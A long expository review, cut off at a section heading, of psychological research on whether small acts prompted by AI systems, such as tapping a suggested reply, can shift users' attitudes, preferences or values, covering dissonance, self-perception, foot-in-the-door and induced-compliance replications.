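# How AI systems may change users' values by prompting small actions

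## How an action can come before the value it seems to express

Many AI systems get people to do small things, such as clicking a video, following an account or accepting a suggested end to a sentence. Suppose a user's friend writes that the city should close its centre to cars. The phone offers three replies, and the user, who has never thought much about the matter, taps "Totally agree". A month later the user holds that opinion quite firmly and brings it up without being asked.

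Social psychologists have argued since the 1950s that people can act first, sometimes for slight or accidental reasons, and come to hold a matching view afterwards. The tap may therefore have come before the opinion it seems to express. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, directed this argument at economists who treat behaviour as a reflection of what people enjoy. If the argument is right, a system could change what its users think without persuading them, through prompted acts (small actions that the system suggests, makes easy or asks for, and that users then perform).

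The tap produced the firmer opinion, though, only if several things happened in sequence. The system prompted an act, and the user performed it. The act then changed how the user saw themselves or what they met next (the friend, encouraged, starts sending articles about car-free cities). Later acts followed from that change, and the system, which records such acts, responded by offering more of the same. Any of these steps may not have happened. The user may have tapped out of politeness and forgotten it by evening. Or they may have been moving towards the view anyway, and the tap was an early sign of that.

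Ariely and Norton argue that passing influences sway a choice, and that people then mistake the result for a stable preference and act on it. They call this "self-herding". As Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe it in *Preference Change Through Choice*, people look at their past behaviour, infer that they must have got something out of it, and carry on in the same way. In one demonstration, thinking about the digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for a bottle of wine. Arbitrary starting points like this can keep affecting a long run of later decisions.

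A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually based on records of past behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) says that platforms have widely dropped explicit ratings because these predict behaviour less well, so the system counts a click whatever the user's reason for it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that assigns these scores. In formal work on preference change, the same term refers to what a person wants, and in one such model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the system's actions can change what the person wants.

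### Attitudes, preferences and values

The user's opinion about cars in this story is an attitude, which Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define as a person's general evaluation of some target, such as a politician, a brand or a traffic policy. It would be a stretch to say that the user's *values* have changed. At the moment of the tap, the attitude was weak, based on few thoughts and no direct experience. Tormala and Rucker say that an attitude can rest partly on people's perceptions of their own behaviour, so a tap might help shape one.

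A preference ranks options, for example a car-free centre above wider roads. Franklin and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish desire, which has a single object, from preference, which compares alternatives. But they define preference much more broadly, to include any mental process behind a liking or disliking. Their claim that AI systems change preferences therefore covers many changes that other researchers would call changes in attitude.

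A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many things. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion, apply across situations and are ranked by each person in order of importance. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one object or situation. On this account, the trade-off among several values guides behaviour. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while giving less weight to hedonism and self-direction.

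For that reason, Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer a person's values from their attitudes. In one of his examples, a person who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant, but might instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. In another, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in a well-known four-item test of materialist values substantially changed how many people counted as materialists, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the problem of the day. To infer values from opinions, a researcher would have to ask many questions across many areas of life and look for consistency, which may not be there. Experiments on prompted acts mostly use a handful of questions about the topic of the act, often asked minutes later, so they measure attitudes. Detecting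 a lasting change in a value would probably take a different kind of study.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and hold that every layer changes over time. Their evidence for changes in values comes largely from differences between generations and from shifts in what people care about as they age. Their evidence for change through action concerns how people rate options they have chosen or rejected, and how they persist in failing projects once they have invested in them. This evidence does not settle whether small actions eventually change people's abstract values.

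### Why acting might change the actor

The oldest explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Holding two inconsistent thoughts, such as "I told my friend I agree" and "I think it's a terrible idea", is uncomfortable, and people try to relieve the discomfort. The user cannot unsend the message but can still change their opinion. Later experimenters found this effect mainly when people felt free to refuse and could foresee an unwelcome result. Outside pressure should weaken the effect because it gives people an excuse. Someone whose boss dictated the reply, for example, has no inconsistency to explain.

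Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from 1967 and 1972, explains the change without discomfort. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, quotes its two postulates. The first is that people come to know their own inner states partly by observing their behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. The second is that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, a person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". On this account, a user asked a month later about cars in the city remembers having agreed and concludes that they must be in favour. The theory predicts most change in people who had little opinion to begin with. It also predicts less change when the situation plainly accounts for the act, and having a ready-made reply within easy reach is a fairly good explanation for why someone sent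 it. Whether users take that into account is an open empirical question.

Commitment, the tendency to act consistently after taking a position or a first step, most directly affects what people do next. It could lead a user from a tap to signing a petition without much change in their values. In dissonance theory, commitment more specifically makes a thought resist change, so that other thoughts have to change to fit it. Sending a message that others can see should commit a user more than a private click does. But a user who has already argued in public for more parking has a commitment on the other side, and one tap is unlikely to change it.

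According to the biased scanning theory, an act changes people through the thinking it requires. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, quotes Elms and Janis's 1965 version, in which a person who has to argue for a position recalls and invents arguments in its favour and considers them with an open mind instead of looking for faults. If so, writing a paragraph should change people more than tapping a reply, and the change could happen even if they did not choose which side to argue.

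Debating competitions offer a good test of that last prediction because organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, after fifteen minutes of preparation but before anyone had spoken. The debaters were already more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers attributed part of the effect to debaters gathering arguments mainly for their own side and then failing to correct for that imbalance. When the same debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, their assigned side had only a weak effect on how they divided it.

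Payment does not appear to cause the scanning. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* describes two experiments testing whether a larger fee brings people into closer contact with opposing arguments. Role-players who had time to hear only half the material listened mostly to arguments against their own view, which they needed for the role. When they had time to hear everything, they listened first to material that supported what they already believed. The size of the fee affected neither their listening nor their attitudes.

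The remaining possible explanation is that an action changes what a person encounters afterwards, rather than how they see themselves. Franklin and colleagues include this in their description of preference change, in which behaviour alters the environment and the environment in turn alters preferences. Someone who follows a social media account sees its posts from then on, and a month of posts may change their values in a way that one tap could not. If this explanation is right, the change should build up over time, and it should disappear if the later material stays the same whether or not the person acted.

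### Where the explanations disagree

Some of these explanations are easiest to tell apart when a person did not choose the act. Dissonance should be slight in these cases, and self-perception should have little effect because the instruction explains the behaviour. Biased scanning and later exposure should operate much as they do for chosen acts. The debaters fit this pattern reasonably well, although they had chosen to enter a debating competition.

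Dissonance and self-perception are harder to separate. In the early 1970s, two research teams thought they could settle the question by reminding people of their initial attitude. If dissonance is at work, the reminder should sharpen the inconsistency and so produce more change, whereas on Bem's theory of self-perception it should strengthen the inner cue and produce less. One team's results favoured self-perception and the other's favoured dissonance. Greenwald objected in 1975 that either theory could have made either prediction. An attitude that a person has just recalled may resist change, so dissonance theory could predict less movement. Self-perception theory could predict more, because behaviour that defies a known attitude can be especially revealing to an observer. For example, a priest with a long record of opposing abortion, seen carrying a placard in favour of it, looks like a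 stronger supporter than the marcher beside him. Greenwald concluded that measuring attitudes would never decide the matter, but allowed that physiological effects might.

*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) reports an experiment in which some participants could blame any unease they felt on an outside stimulus. When they had committed themselves to a position they would normally reject, being able to blame the stimulus removed the attitude change, compared with people who had little choice. When they already found the position acceptable, their attitudes changed anyway. The paper proposes that dissonance explains attitude change after acts a person disagrees with, and that self-perception explains it after acts the person finds acceptable.

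If that division is right, self-perception is the more likely mechanism for most prompted acts, since people tend to ignore suggestions they find objectionable. Kanwal and Tran, summarising later research, report that choices change preferences most often where the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A system that prompts only acts people already accept may therefore shape weak or uncertain opinions more often than it reverses firm ones. That could still matter a good deal if it shifts many people's opinions on many subjects in the same direction.

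### The act and what came with it

Nearly every prompted act comes with information. The user who tapped "Totally agree" had also just read a friend's opinion and seen three possible answers to it. The *effect of exposure* is the change in a person caused by the information or arguments they encounter. The *effect of acting* is any further change caused by performing the act itself. If a user follows an account and reads its posts for a month, any change the posts cause is an effect of exposure, even though following the account led the user to see them.

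To separate the effect of acting from the effect of information, a study must give everyone the same information and have only some people act. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* (Sarup, 1981) used a design of this kind, comparing a group that played a role, a group that received material passively and a control group on issues of low and high importance. On a phone, one group could see suggested replies and send one, while another saw the same replies with the button disabled. Both groups would then have to receive the same messages and articles, so that differences in later exposure don't affect the result. The study must also assign users to the groups at random, because comparing users who tapped "agree" with users who declined would mostly show that those who tapped already favored the idea more.

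A control group that reads the same information as people who are asked to act may not take in the same things. In the main experiment of Greenwald's 1969 paper, fifty students first said whether they favoured a general or a specialised university education. A booklet then assigned each of them a side to write for. Before writing anything, they all judged the same ten statements and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured specialisation. Those expecting to argue for specialised education averaged 12.0, and those expecting to argue for general education averaged 9.4. The expectation seems to have changed how they read. Students preparing to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from one side as from the other, while students preparing to defend it heavily favoured their own side. Some of what looks like an effect of acting may therefore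 come from preparing to act, though Greenwald suspected that this effect of preparation would fail on familiar issues, where people have their rebuttals ready.

AI tools also complicate the distinction between the effect of acting and the effect of exposure to arguments. A student who writes an essay unaided has to find the arguments rather than being shown them, so any change they cause counts as an effect of acting. When an assistant drafts the essay, it supplies the arguments, and the user reads them before accepting the draft. The finished text could be identical, but most of its influence would now count as exposure, and only accepting and sending it would count as acting.

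## Small requests and essays written to order: the founding experiments and their replications

Most claims that a small act can change the person who performs it are based on two kinds of experiment. In foot-in-the-door experiments, a researcher makes a trivial request, later makes a much larger one, and counts how many people agree to the second. In induced-compliance experiments, people argue for something they oppose and then say what they think of it. The first kind measures behaviour and the second measures a stated attitude, usually to a single policy or task, so drawing conclusions about values from either requires extrapolation.

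### Soap and road signs

Freedman and Fraser published the original foot-in-the-door experiments in 1966. In one of them, a caller from the "California Consumers' Group" telephoned women in Palo Alto chosen at random from the phone directory. He asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps, and went through the questions with those who agreed. He made the same request of others, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call back if he needed them. He described the organisation and its survey to the rest without asking for anything. Three days later all of these women received another call, and a control group received its first. This time the request was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products.

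In the better-known experiment, researchers went to people's homes and asked them either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. This made four different small requests, and a control group received none of them. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each resident had received, if any, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would have hidden most of the house.

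| Large request | What came before it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour household visit | Request for a survey, with the questions then asked | 52.8% |
| Two-hour household visit | Request for a survey, with no questions asked | 33.3% |
| Two-hour household visit | Description of the group and survey only | 27.8% |
| Two-hour household visit | Nothing | 22% |
| Huge safe-driving sign | Request to display a small safe-driving sign | 76% |
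| Huge safe-driving sign | Any of the other three small requests | 47% |
| Huge safe-driving sign | Nothing | Under 20% |

These percentages cover everyone the researchers approached, including people who turned down the small request. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points this out because the technique is supposed to depend on people having said yes. In the telephone study, only about two thirds of the women agreed to the survey, and none of those who refused it later accepted the visit, so roughly 79% of the women who answered the soap questions went on to accept the visit. The fair comparison with the control group's 22% is the percentage for everyone approached, rather than this 79%, because the control group also includes women who would have refused the survey.

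The women who only heard a description of the survey are the most useful group for separating the effect of acting from that of exposure. They knew about the organisation and had spoken to its caller, yet they accepted the visit only about six percentage points more often than women who had never heard of it. Being asked to take the survey added another five or six points, and answering its questions added nearly twenty more. Doing something therefore appeared to matter a good deal more than hearing about it. But the study split 156 women into four groups, and with only about forty in each, even the twenty-point gap could be due to chance. The women who answered questions also spent longer on the phone, so they may have accepted the visit more often because they had come to trust the caller more.

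In the road-sign study, 47% of the residents who were asked to sign a petition to keep California beautiful later accepted the road sign, more than twice the rate in the control group. This is odd if people learn what they care about by watching what they do. Displaying a small road-safety sign could teach residents that they care about road safety, but signing a petition about California's beauty should not. A later experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976), also found that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue. When they did, a persuasive message and a small request had a cumulative effect, which suggests that exposure to arguments and the act of agreeing each contributed.

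One explanation is that people draw a broader conclusion about themselves, such as "I'm someone who helps with good causes". Another is that a pleasant exchange with one stranger makes the next stranger easier to deal with. Freedman and Fraser did not report how many residents agreed to the small requests, only that the numbers were similar across groups, so being asked may have produced some of the effect even without any act. Both experiments measured only whether people agreed to the larger request. A resident who agreed to the sign may have cared more about road safety than before, or may just have found it harder to refuse.

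If the broader explanation is right, a software system's small requests would not need to match the large one that came later. A user who had agreed to several harmless requests might be slightly more willing to agree to the next, whatever it was, and the records would look as though the user's interests had shifted.

### How large the effect is, and when it fails

Several research teams have since pooled the results of many foot-in-the-door studies. Guéguen, in *Compliance and the Four Walls Technique*, lists five such reviews between 1983 and 2005, all showing an effect on compliance. The effect is much smaller than the original experiments suggest. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put it at a correlation of .17 even under optimal conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that correlation would mean about 58% agreed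 after a small request and about 42% without one. By the same measure, the soap survey produced a correlation of about .3, and the small road-safety sign more than .5. Even .17 may be too high, because the studies behind it date from a time when researchers did not register their plans in advance and disappointing results often went unpublished.

Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique required a prosocial topic, such as a request on behalf of a good cause, which limits how far the result applies to commercial products. Signing a petition might lead people to see themselves as kind and so agree to put up a road sign, but that self-image is less relevant when an app asks for a star rating and then a subscription, since neither request serves a good cause.

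The length of the delay between the two requests made no difference. This is perhaps the most interesting finding about lasting influence, because an effect that came only from momentum, or from embarrassment at refusing the same person minutes later, should fade over days. Offering an incentive with the first request did make a difference, as self-perception theory predicts, because a reward gives people another explanation for having said yes.

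The same review covered the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then asks for something smaller. This produced a correlation of .15, but only when the smaller request followed quickly. The result is hard to explain with a simple version of self-perception. If agreeing teaches people that they are helpful, refusing should teach them that they are not, and make them less likely to agree to the smaller request. Presumably some other pressure, such as feeling obliged to return a concession, briefly outweighs this effect.

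Burger (1999) argued in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that several processes combine to produce the effect, and identified six that a small request can set off: self-perception, reactance (the urge to resist when one feels pushed), conformity, consistency, attributions about why one agreed, and commitment. These processes can work against each other. Someone who has just signed a petition may want to be consistent but also resent being asked for more, and whether they agree depends on which feeling is stronger. This is very plausible as a description of people but less satisfying as a theory, because with six processes available it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. To test it, a researcher would have to say beforehand which processes a given request will trigger.

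Some experiments have tested when the effect breaks down. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a different one make the larger request, either immediately or two days later. People who had agreed to a small request were more likely than a control group to accept the larger one in every condition but one. Reactance could explain such an exception, for instance if the small request starts to look like a trick when the same person immediately asks for more. A chatbot is often in that position, since it makes both requests and seldom waits two days between them.

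The effect may also depend on who receives the request. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (2003), Burger and Guadagno asked some students to sign a letter urging the president to support aid for the homeless. A few days later, a caller asked all the students to help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared in students with high self-concept clarity, meaning a clear and settled idea of who they are. This is a little surprising because self-perception is supposed to work best where inner cues are weak, which might suggest that people with a vague self-image would be the easiest to move. Perhaps a person needs a fairly definite self-image before one signature can add anything to it, or perhaps people with a clear self-image care more about acting in line with it.

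Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products study in Poland in 2003 and in Ukraine in 2013. Macmillan Learning recommends their paper to teachers for discussing why some studies may not replicate even when researchers repeat the procedure exactly. A phone request to let half a dozen unknown men into the home for two hours means different things in different decades, and hardly anybody would accept it now. A fair modern test would need a large request that people today sometimes grant.

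### From one dollar to free choice

Foot-in-the-door studies leave researchers to guess at attitudes, whereas induced-compliance experiments measure them directly. Festinger and Carlsmith published the most famous induced-compliance experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately boring tasks. The experimenter then paid some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. When the students later rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5, the average rating was 1.35 among those paid one dollar, −0.05 among those paid twenty, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie.

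The result was the opposite of what one would expect if larger rewards produced larger changes. Cognitive dissonance could explain it. Twenty dollars was a good reason to tell a small lie, but a student who had lied for one dollar lacked that excuse and could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite interesting after all.

Later researchers mostly varied participants' sense of choice instead of their pay. In the standard version, students write a short essay in favour of a policy they dislike, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write it. Like the one-dollar payment, the reminder leaves students without an excuse for what they wrote. Students who felt free to refuse should therefore change their attitudes more, and for decades researchers reported that they did.

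The early experiments often reported very large effects. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) modeled *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had thirty participants, ten in each condition, and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Typical effects in social psychology are between 0.3 and 0.43. An effect of 2.40 would mean that nearly everyone in one group ended up above the average of the other, which would be a surprisingly large change in opinion after a few minutes of writing.

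### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues ran their version in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 students. After exclusions, 3,822 remained for the main comparison. Most of the students they removed had guessed the study's purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the following year. They also excluded one laboratory that had lost more than half its participants.

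Each student read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used other unpopular ideas, one of which was holding classes at six in the morning.) Two of the three groups then learned that the committee already had enough arguments against the rise and wanted only arguments in favour. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a form to sign. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. The third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that future committees might look into.

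Two features of the design improve on most earlier work. In nearly all the laboratories, students had rated the policy at least a week beforehand, so the researchers could measure change instead of inferring it from differences between groups. The neutral essay also provided a comparison group whose writing did not contradict their own views. Older designs often compared only people who freely chose to write against their own view with people who were instructed to, and the instructed writers might have felt some dissonance too.

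| | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change, where measured | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

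Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to what they thought of the policy. The effect size for high against low choice was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so even a small effect in the predicted direction is very unlikely. However, students who had freely argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than students who had written a neutral essay, with an effect size of 0.26 for attitudes after the essay and 0.31 for change since the earlier session.

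Both findings held when the researchers averaged four questions about the policy instead of using one, and when they excluded students who had refused to write or had slipped in arguments for the side they were told to argue against. The main analysis included these students. Earlier studies routinely dropped such people, which can create the appearance of an effect where there is none, because students who defy the instructions are likely to be those with the strongest views, who are also the least likely to change.

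After arguing for higher fees, the students moved about one point, from very close to the bottom of the scale to about 2.6 out of 9, and were still firmly against paying more. Students who had written about something else moved about half as far, so the essay itself accounts for roughly half a point. The other half probably arose partly because a person who starts at 1 can only go up. Hearing that a committee is seriously considering a rise may also make it seem a little less outrageous. The students gave their ratings as soon as they had finished writing, so it is unknown whether the essay's effect lasted until the next day.

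For tools that draft text, the finding that choice made no difference matters as much as the half-point shift. Students who were told to write changed their opinions just as much as those who had agreed freely, whereas dissonance theory implies that an employee whose boss dictates a message need not come to believe it. If the finding holds elsewhere, an employer that requires staff to write in praise of a policy could shift their opinions of it about as much as one that politely invites them to.

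### The argument over choice

*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds jointly to several commentaries on the replication. In the most serious objection, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who simply received an instruction rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. If so, the two groups were in much the same state, which would explain why the experiment found no difference between them.

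This worry is reasonable, because modern consent forms stress the freedom to refuse, and one brisk instruction may not undo that. Sleegers and colleagues checked the point against earlier studies that had reported how free participants felt. Their own low-choice group felt freer than most of the earlier low-choice groups. But in nine of the earlier studies the low-choice group had felt freer still, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. A critic could answer that those nine results were flukes, but that would cast doubt on the literature the critic is trying to defend.

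Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data by how free students reported feeling rather than by the instruction they had received. Among students who had argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported high freedom of choice moved towards the essay's position. Pauer and colleagues concluded that the sense of choice is crucial, as the original theory held, and that changes in laboratory settings over the years may explain why the traditional manipulation failed.

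Their analysis loses the advantage of random assignment. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with very strong views may have felt less free while writing and also been less likely to change their minds, in which case strength of opinion would explain the whole pattern. They also note that the relationship was reversed among students who wrote a neutral essay, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. The order of the questions is another problem, because students gave their opinion of the policy before saying how free they had felt. Someone who had become slightly more favourable to higher fees might well remember having been happy to write the essay.

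Both objections are hard to reconcile with the randomised result. If attitudes change in proportion to how free people feel, then a reminder that raised felt freedom by two points on a nine-point scale should have produced at least some extra change, and it produced none. If dissonance instead sets in only above some threshold of felt freedom, the groups should still have differed, because ratings of felt freedom varied widely within each group and more of the instructed students than of the invited ones should have fallen below almost any threshold. Sleegers and colleagues observe that dissonance researchers have never agreed on which of these relationships the theory implies. An experiment with several levels of choice, including one where refusing is difficult, would help if an ethics committee allowed it.

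Other suggestions were more ad hoc. Students may have blamed their unease on the pandemic or a nervous experimenter, the essays may have been too long, or the short filler task beforehand may have distracted people. Sleegers and colleagues reply that unease about the pandemic should also have weakened the effect of writing, which still appeared. They add that if a brief unrelated task is enough to abolish dissonance, then dissonance can hardly occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always doing something. It would be just as unlikely during phone use, since people mostly pick up their phones in the middle of something else.

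Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann asked more generally whether a failure to replicate a classic finding is noise or signal, and they favoured treating large multi-site studies as strong signals. They noted that when such studies fail, the results usually vary little between sites, which counts against the defence that an effect depends on local conditions. Eminent researchers are also no more successful at replicating findings. Both points apply to the 39 laboratories, since several had long experience with dissonance experiments and the researchers found no statistically significant variation between sites.

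The older evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies, nearly all of them older, that used essays and varied how much choice participants had. Among the studies other than their own, the median had between thirteen and fourteen people in each condition, and none had registered its plan in advance. A study of that size reaches statistical significance only if it observes an effect of about 0.8 or larger. A 2011 meta-analysis put the average effect for induced compliance at 0.81, which is roughly what one would expect if journals had mostly published the studies that reached significance, whatever the true effect was.

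Sleegers and colleagues claim to have shown that one widely used way of demonstrating dissonance theory is unreliable, not that the theory is false. The dispute continued in 2025, when Harmon-Jones and colleagues published methodological advice under the title "Valid replications require valid methods". Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?* replied that psychology journals still report far more successes than studies of their usual size could produce.

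### What could have moved the students

The remaining half-point difference between the two kinds of essay still needs an explanation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that this difference tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. That view has some merit, because Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and the emphasis on choice came later. Students who argued for higher fees also reported more discomfort than those who wrote on a neutral topic, and considerably more conflict (effect size 0.58).

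But if that discomfort had driven the change, controlling for it should have shrunk the gap between the essay groups. When the analysis controlled for feelings of conflict, the gap instead grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points, because the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the policy. This does not rule out dissonance, because the students described their feelings only at the end, and someone who has relieved their discomfort by changing their mind may remember less of it. The firmest opponents also had the most to feel conflicted about. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious here too, since they had not designed the study to trace the role of feelings.

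They are less cautious in rejecting self-perception, which they think the students' discomfort contradicts. That seems too quick, because a person can feel uncomfortable for one reason and change their mind for another. The result on choice is better evidence against self-perception, which predicts that students instructed to write their essays would infer less from them and change less than students given a choice. Nearly all the students also had very clear opinions to begin with, and self-perception should be weakest in people who do.

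Biased scanning fits the results more easily. A student who spends five minutes thinking only of reasons for higher fees (smaller classes, say, or better laboratories) will have those reasons in mind when asked about fees, whether or not they volunteered. Similarly, the debaters leaned towards sides they had been assigned at random. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they may not be able to rule out biased scanning, but their data allow a partial test because raters scored how persuasive each student's arguments were. If students persuaded themselves, those who wrote more persuasive arguments should have changed their views more, once the analysis adjusts for their initial views.

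Students' answers may also have changed without their opinions changing. A student who has just told a committee why fees should rise may feel a bit silly ticking "strongly disagree" a minute later. This kind of commitment could keep a person's statements consistent for a while without changing what they would say to a friend. One way to find out would be to ask again a month later, in an unrelated survey.

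If the students changed their views because they had to think up arguments, the experiment gives little reason to worry that tapping "Totally agree" will change users' views, since a tap requires no arguments. If they changed their views because they had gone on record, a tap that friends can see might have nearly as much effect as an essay. The experiment also had no group that read another student's case for higher fees without writing anything, so it can't show whether writing three paragraphs changes people more than reading them does. That comparison matters for writing assistants, because their users may mostly read.

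## Clicks, choices and targeted adverts: what people infer from their own selections

The students who argued for higher fees started firmly against them, so a shift in their opinions needed explaining. Picking a film from a recommended list is harder to interpret, because people mostly pick things they already like. Suppose someone picks a documentary about octopuses and is still talking about octopuses a month later. Choosing the film may have changed them, or watching it may have, or they may always have been likely to enjoy it.

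Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since 1956, when Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment. Chen and Risen describe the usual design in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. A participant rates or ranks a set of goods, chooses between two they placed close together, and then rates or ranks the whole set again. The spread is the distance the chosen item moves up plus the distance the rejected item moves down. For over fifty years, experimenters kept finding a positive spread. Most attributed this to cognitive dissonance, since giving something up is more comfortable if it wasn't much good, though self-perception would also explain it.

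### Liking that was there before the choice

Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the spread would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose a person rates two mugs 5 out of 10 each, but ratings are rough, and their true liking is 5.5 for the blue mug and 4.5 for the green one. They pick the blue mug. When they rate the mugs again, they give 5.5 and 4.5. The ratings now differ by 1 point in favour of the chosen mug, although the person likes both mugs exactly as much as before.

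This can happen even if the second rating is no more accurate than the first. Over many such people, the errors in the second rating would cancel out and leave an average gap of 1. The experimenter picked this pair because its first ratings were equal, so the errors in those ratings do not cancel out. Someone who actually liked the green mug more would pick it, and the experimenter would then count the green mug's rise as spread too.

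A 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom shows how easily this can mislead. They tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, using stickers and sweets. For each child, they found three items that the child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between the first two, and then offered the rejected item against the third. Children picked the rejected item only 37% of the time, compared with 53% in a group that had received the first item without choosing it. This could happen even if the children had not turned against the item they rejected. Three items have six possible orders of preference, and a child who takes the first over the second has probably ruled out three of them. In two of the remaining three, the third item beats the second. A child whose tastes never changed would therefore pick the rejected item about a third of the time, close to the observed 37%.

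Adding a control group did not solve the problem in the older experiments. Brehm and his successors had some people rate the goods twice without choosing between them. About a quarter of the people who did choose picked the item they had rated lower, and the experimenters dropped them from the analysis. The experimenters then compared the remaining choosers with the whole control group, which still included people who would have picked their lower-rated item.

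Chen and Risen stated their objection as a theorem. If ratings and choices both reflect liking, and ratings do so imperfectly, then the method should produce spread on average even when liking is stable. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The proof assumes that the average gap between two items stays the same from the first rating to the second. In general the gap will shrink, because the experimenter chose the pair by its first ratings and part of that gap was error. If the first gap were wide enough, nearly everyone would choose the higher-rated item and the spread could be negative. This problem doesn't arise with the two mugs, because their first ratings were equal. Data are needed to show how much the flaw matters in real experiments, and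 Chen and Risen had collected some.

In one experiment, eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and, at some point, chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Among the half who chose between the two rankings, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose only after the second ranking, but the print they later chose had already gained an average of 1.75 places before they knew they would have to choose between those two. The difference between the groups was well within chance. In the group that chose last, the average gap between the two prints had barely shrunk, from 2 places to about 1.9, so the disputed step in the proof made little difference here.

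These students made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters, so they may have had little to regret. In a second experiment, a hundred students each received whichever of the two prints they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), with a Cohen's d of about 0.38, compared with about 0.15 in the first experiment. If the difference is real, choosing a print raised it by about one place out of fifteen relative to the other print, and roughly half of the spread that a traditional experiment would have credited to the choice was present before the choice was made.

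Some later experiments avoid the flaw. In some of these, people choose without knowing which item they are picking, so their choice can't reveal what they like. Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spread appears in these experiments too. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* pooled the experiments free of the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, from the same year, reported a large preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, with real incentives, and found no support for the claim that merely choosing an option makes people prefer it. Both results could be right, because people may find less that is new to like in a gamble with known odds and prizes than in a painting. Choosing probably does raise people's liking for the thing they chose, at least in matters of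 taste where the options were nearly tied, but by a good deal less than the older literature suggested.

### Why click records can't settle it

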